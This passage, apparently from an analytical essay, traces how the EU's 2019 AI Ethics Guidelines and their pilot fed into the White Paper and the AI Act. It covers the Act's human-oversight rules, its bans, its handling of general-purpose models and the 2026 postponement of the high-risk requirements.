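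The international assessment mechanism has made less progress. The nearest equivalent is the reporting framework of the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 started under Japan's presidency in 2023. Companies that develop advanced AI use the framework to report on their own practices, so, like ALTAI, it relies on them to describe themselves honestly.

### What other countries have done

By 2025, what the EU wanted from the three countries named in 2019 had changed. According to the annex to the European Commission's *An International Digital Strategy for the European Union* (2025), the EU's AI Office had signed an arrangement on AI safety with Singapore and had begun exchanges with Japan's AI safety institute. The Commission also wanted to pursue cooperation on safety with Canada.

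None of these entries mentions ethics guidelines. The planned work with other safety institutes concerns joint testing of general-purpose AI models, and further cooperation with Japan would cover innovation and the uptake of AI. Among the examples of future cooperation, only the one for Australia mentions governance and regulation. *EU-LAC Digital Alliance* (EEAS, 2025), a page by the EU's diplomatic service, describes the strategy as a way to boost competitiveness through "technological sovereignty".

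The three countries have not followed the EU into comprehensive legislation. Canada's AI bill lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. Japan passed a law in May 2025 that promotes AI and imposes no fines, and Singapore has relied mainly on voluntary frameworks. In this respect, Japan and Singapore are closer to the Commission's 2019 approach than the EU now is. South Korea, which the alliance project had considered as a later partner, has moved further towards the EU's approach. Its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, sets extra requirements for "high-impact" systems.

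In its account of a July 2025 meeting in São Paulo, the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS) says that Europe and Latin America "share a human-centric approach", though it has an interest in saying so. An adviser from the EU's AI Office gave a keynote speech on the AI Act, but the joint projects discussed were mostly practical. One was a network of supercomputers with an initial budget of €3 million, more than the whole contract for the alliance project.

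Delegates also discussed Brazil's and Chile's plans to regulate AI, which the page describes as an exercise of "national technological sovereignty". Both countries' bills sort AI systems by risk, as the EU does, so European influence is likely. Their governments still have good reason to present the resulting laws as their own, and Brazilian legislators may depart from the European model to suit their country.

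## From voluntary guidance to binding law

The EU's AI Act did not exist in April 2019, and the Communication did not promise such a law. The Commission said only that it would evaluate the outcome of the pilot phase and "propose any next steps". Separately, it was reviewing whether EU law on product safety and liability still worked for AI. Brazil and Chile could look to the AI Act when they later drafted their bills.

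Journalists disagreed about what this meant. Agence Europe's *Ethical dimension of artificial intelligence* described a one-year trial that would show the Commission whether companies followed the seven requirements or it had to regulate. Meyer reported that there was "no official talk yet" of rules, though the guidelines could feed into legislation one day. Meyer's reading was closer to the text, because the Commission had not said how many companies needed to adopt the requirements or what would happen if too few did. Without those criteria, it would be hard to say that industry had failed a trial.

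### The ethics-washing dispute

This vagueness helped critics who suspected ethics-washing. Thomas Metzinger, the expert group member who had helped draft the deleted red lines, made the charge in the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* in April 2019, arguing that industry cultivates debates about ethics to delay regulation. He still thought the guidelines were the best in the world on the subject.

BEUC, the digital rights organisation Access Now and ANEC, which represents consumers in standard-setting, jointly made a more practical request for a map of existing law. The map would have shown where voluntary guidance was being used in place of a missing law.

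Smuha replies that the expert group took the charge seriously. A small legal task force went through the draft to remove passages that seemed to support it, and the final text states that the guidelines are not intended to replace "current or future policymaking or regulation". She considers complaints about the guidelines' voluntary status misdirected, because the Commission had asked for voluntary guidelines and expert groups cannot make law. She adds that the Commission was speeding up its review of several existing laws and that nobody had declared a moratorium on new ones.

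This is a better defence of the expert group than of the Commission, which had chosen the group's task. Without a moratorium, the Commission was free to legislate, but that does not show that it intended to. Smuha's best evidence is the group's next publication.

### What prompted the law

On 26 June 2019, the day the pilot phase opened, the expert group published its policy and investment recommendations. Smuha reports that the group called on the EU to explore binding rules for the critical concerns listed in the guidelines. It also asked the EU to consider requiring traceability (records from which someone can reconstruct how a system reached a result), auditability and advance oversight for AI systems that could significantly affect people's lives. It suggested surveillance and citizen scoring as other possible subjects for rules.

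"Explore" and "consider" are cautious verbs, but half the group's members came from companies and lobby associations, and they had now endorsed a document that pointed towards regulation. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that the exercise was meant to prevent it.

Three weeks later, on 16 July, Ursula von der Leyen promised to propose legislation on the "human and ethical implications" of AI within her first 100 days as Commission president. The pilot survey closed on 1 December 2019, the day she took office, so the pilot cannot have prompted her pledge.

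The expert group's recommendations might have prompted von der Leyen's pledge to legislate on AI. Smuha writes that the pledge came "following" them, but its coming three weeks later is weak evidence that they caused it. Von der Leyen also needed the European Parliament to elect her on the day she published the pledge, and Parliament had asked for EU rules on robotics as early as 2017. Nobody can say which of these mattered most without a record of how she or her staff wrote the pledge.

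Within the 100 days, on 19 February 2020, the Commission published a White Paper that set out options and invited comments, instead of the legislation von der Leyen had pledged. The legislative proposal followed on 21 April 2021, more than a year after her deadline.

### What the pilot contributed

The delay gave the Commission time to use the pilot's results. Its *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) contains one substantive sentence on them, which reports that existing law already reflected some of the seven requirements but in many sectors did not specifically cover transparency, traceability and human oversight.

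This partly answered the consumer groups' request to identify the gaps. It is an odd result for a checklist trial, because companies can report that a question about human oversight is confusing, but lawyers have to read the statutes to establish whether the law on medical devices or consumer credit already requires such oversight. The Commission did not explain how it got from the feedback to the finding. The expert group had also called for mandatory traceability before any company had completed the survey, so the pilot at most confirmed what the group already believed.

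The Commission also acted because it feared that companies would face different rules in each country. Denmark had launched a prototype data ethics seal, Malta had a voluntary certification system, and Germany's Data Ethics Commission wanted five levels of regulation, from none to a complete ban. This concern about the internal market would have existed without any ethics guidelines.

The Commission concluded that the EU might need a new law specifically on AI. The law's requirements would apply only to "high-risk" applications, which would normally be those put to a risky use in a risky sector, such as healthcare or transport. Software that schedules hospital appointments would not count as high-risk, because its use is not risky. Recruitment software and remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in public places, would always count.

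For these applications, the European Commission listed six possible kinds of mandatory requirement:

- training data
- record-keeping
- information about the system and its limits
- robustness and accuracy
- human oversight
- special rules for remote biometric identification

Most of the seven requirements are recognisable here, but societal and environmental well-being is missing. Elsewhere in the White Paper, the Commission wrote that developers should consider the environmental impact of AI throughout a system's life, but it did not propose to require this.

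The Commission also wanted high-risk systems to be checked before they went on sale, and suggested a voluntary quality label for all other AI. The label would have given careful companies a visible reward, which ALTAI did not. The Commission left the label out of its 2021 proposal and settled for voluntary codes of conduct.

In that proposal's explanatory memorandum, the Commission said the proposal fulfilled von der Leyen's political commitment. It wrote that the requirements for high-risk systems derived from the Ethics Guidelines, which organisations had piloted. By this account, the law began with a political promise and took much of its content from the guidelines, and the dates are consistent with that.

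However, the reference to the pilot overstates what was tested, because the organisations had tested a questionnaire and nobody had tested the legal requirements. In another passage, the Commission wrote that ALTAI had gone through the pilot, but ALTAI was the list that resulted from it.

### The seven requirements in the AI Act

The AI Act places most of its duties on "providers", who develop an AI system or sell it under their own name, and some on "deployers", who use it in their work. High-risk systems include AI in regulated products such as medical devices, and AI for uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring and marking exams.

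| Requirement of 2019 | Main provisions in the AI Act | Who has a binding duty |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Article 14 (human oversight), Article 27 (fundamental rights impact assessment) | Providers of high-risk systems; under Article 27, public bodies and certain private deployers |
| Technical robustness and safety | Article 9 (risk management), Article 15 (accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity) | Providers of high-risk systems |
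| Privacy and data governance | Article 10 (quality of data sets); privacy remains mainly a matter for the GDPR | Providers of high-risk systems |
| Transparency | Articles 11 to 13 (documentation, logs, instructions), Article 50 (notices and labels for the public) | Providers of high-risk systems; under Article 50, also those who provide or use chatbots, deepfakes and some other AI |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Article 10 (checks for bias), Article 27, Article 95 (codes on inclusive design) | Providers of high-risk systems for bias checks; inclusive design is voluntary |
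| Societal and environmental well-being | Article 95 (voluntary codes of conduct) | Almost nobody |
| Accountability | Articles 9, 11 and 12 (risk management, documentation and logs), with checks before sale and fines | Mainly providers of high-risk systems |

The AI Act made some of the Communication's vaguest demands much firmer. The Communication called for "careful consideration" before anyone used AI around elections. Under Annex III of the Act, a system meant to influence how people vote is high-risk and subject to all the duties of that category. The Communication also treated equal access for people with disabilities as a design aim, which is now a legal duty for providers of high-risk systems.

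Under the Communication, an AI system had to have a fall-back plan. Article 15 makes a backup plan optional, as one of the ways a provider may make a system robust.

The AI Act also relies less on outside auditing than the Commission's earlier documents suggested. The Communication called for auditors to be able to examine applications that affect fundamental rights, and the White Paper mentioned independent testing centres. Under the Act, providers of most Annex III systems, including recruitment software, check their own compliance before sale, and outside bodies are involved mainly in assessing biometric systems. Companies also assessed themselves under ALTAI, but authorities can now demand the documents and impose fines.

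### Human oversight from 2019 to Article 14

The Communication described human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command oversight, and left organisations to choose. The White Paper gave examples instead. If an AI system rejected a claim for social security benefits, the rejection could take effect only after a person had approved it. A rejected credit card application could take effect at once, as long as a person could review it later. A driverless car could have a stop button or be designed to stop by itself in poor visibility. These examples are easier to apply than the three labels because the oversight in them depends on the harm a wrong decision does before anyone can undo it. Someone refused benefits may have rent to pay before a review is finished, while a credit card applicant can usually wait.

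In Article 14, legislators required providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, but did not prescribe any of these forms of oversight. The developer of the hospital's scan-reading software must therefore enable radiologists to understand its limits, interpret its output, notice when it malfunctions, overrule it and stop it safely. The developer must also enable them to stay aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Under Article 26, the hospital must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

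Much of the Communication survives in Article 14 of the AI Act. The freedom not to use the system in a particular situation comes from human-in-command, and the monitoring comes from human-on-the-loop. In 2019 the Commission doubted that a person could or should intervene in every decision, and Article 14 contains no general duty to do so. The main exception is remote biometric identification, where two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though EU or national law can lift this rule for the police and for border and asylum authorities. Article 14 omits the broadest part of human-in-command, the oversight of a system's wider economic and social effects.

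The Communication let developers make up for weak human oversight with more testing and stricter governance. The AI Act requires oversight in proportion to a system's risks, autonomy and context. It treats accuracy and robustness as separate duties, so extra testing no longer makes it acceptable to build a system that nobody can overrule.

The word "commensurate" still leaves a lot to judgement. A radiologist who confirms hundreds of readings a day may start to agree with the system out of habit, and Article 14 only requires the developer to make it possible for her to stay vigilant.

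### What stayed voluntary

The seven requirements were meant for every AI system. The AI Act made most of them binding for a limited set of systems and left them voluntary for the rest. In its 2023 negotiating position, Parliament had proposed a broader article under which everyone covered by the law would make their best efforts to follow six general principles, which matched all of the seven requirements except accountability.

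The final law has no such article, but all seven principles appear in Recital 27 as "non-binding ethical principles". Recitals explain the purpose of a law and help courts interpret it, but they create no duties of their own. According to Recital 7, the rules for high-risk systems should take the Ethics Guidelines into account. Recital 165 encourages companies to apply elements of the guidelines voluntarily, and Article 95 provides for codes of conduct to help them do so.

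Environmental well-being depends almost entirely on these codes, and companies can choose whether to sign up to one on energy-efficient training. The clearest binding exception is that providers of general-purpose AI models must document each model's known or estimated energy consumption, although this duty does not limit how much energy a model may use.

### What the 2019 text did not contain

The Communication contained no bans. The European Commission's web page *AI Act* lists nine practices that the law prohibits, including social scoring, emotion recognition at work and in schools, and, with exceptions, real-time facial recognition by the police in public places. Legislators thus wrote versions of two of Metzinger's "red lines" into law five years after the expert group dropped that term.

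Neither the Communication nor the Commission's 2021 proposal specifically addressed general-purpose models, the large models behind products such as ChatGPT, which people can use for almost anything. As the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) explains, Parliament and the Council added a chapter on these models during the negotiations. The Communication's impact-based approach would have been difficult to apply to them because it depended on a system's setting, and the same model may be used to recommend a novel or discuss a cancer diagnosis. The chapter therefore regulates models by their capabilities, with extra duties for the most powerful.

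### What applies in December 2026

Much of the AI Act already applies:

- Since February 2025, eight of the nine bans.
- Since August 2025, the duties for providers of general-purpose models.
- Since 2 August 2026, most of the transparency duties in Article 50, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine. On the same day, as EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reports, the Commission and national authorities began enforcement, and the rules on general-purpose models became enforceable too.
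- Since 2 December 2026, the ninth ban, on AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent or child sexual abuse material. Providers whose systems were on the market before August must now also mark synthetic content.

The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, which include Articles 9 to 15 and Article 27, do not apply yet. These rules cover nearly everything in the Act that comes from the seven requirements. Of the provisions in the table that bind companies, only Article 50 applies now.

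The rules for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a "digital omnibus", a package of amendments that would delay the start until technical standards were ready, with a final deadline. The European Parliament and the Council preferred fixed dates, and their *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set these at 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The amendments came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original date.

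The main reason was that the standards were late. A company that follows the EU's official technical standards can presume that it complies with the law, and without them it has to work out for itself what "commensurate" oversight means. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's timeline. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still working on the rest. Many member states were also late in setting up the authorities that would supervise the rules.

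The postponement allows more systems to avoid the high-risk requirements, because those already on the market when the requirements take effect are largely exempt until their design changes significantly. If the three-person startup releases its software for sorting job applications before December 2027, it can keep selling the same version afterwards without meeting those requirements. Data protection and equality law would still apply. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

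The European Parliament and Council also softened the duty to train staff. Companies must now take measures to support their employees' understanding of AI, but need not guarantee any particular level. The EU's AI Office must produce a questionnaire, with an automated tool, to help deployers comply with the requirement for a fundamental rights impact assessment. This closely resembles the expert group's ALTAI, but supports a legal duty.

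Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". She thinks the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU only gained time. She is right that the core requirements for most high-risk systems survived, but the other changes were more than cosmetic, since the legislators added a ban and moved AI in machinery from the AI Act's main regime to the law on machines. The extra time will help little unless the remaining standards are ready well before December 2027, because companies need months to implement them.
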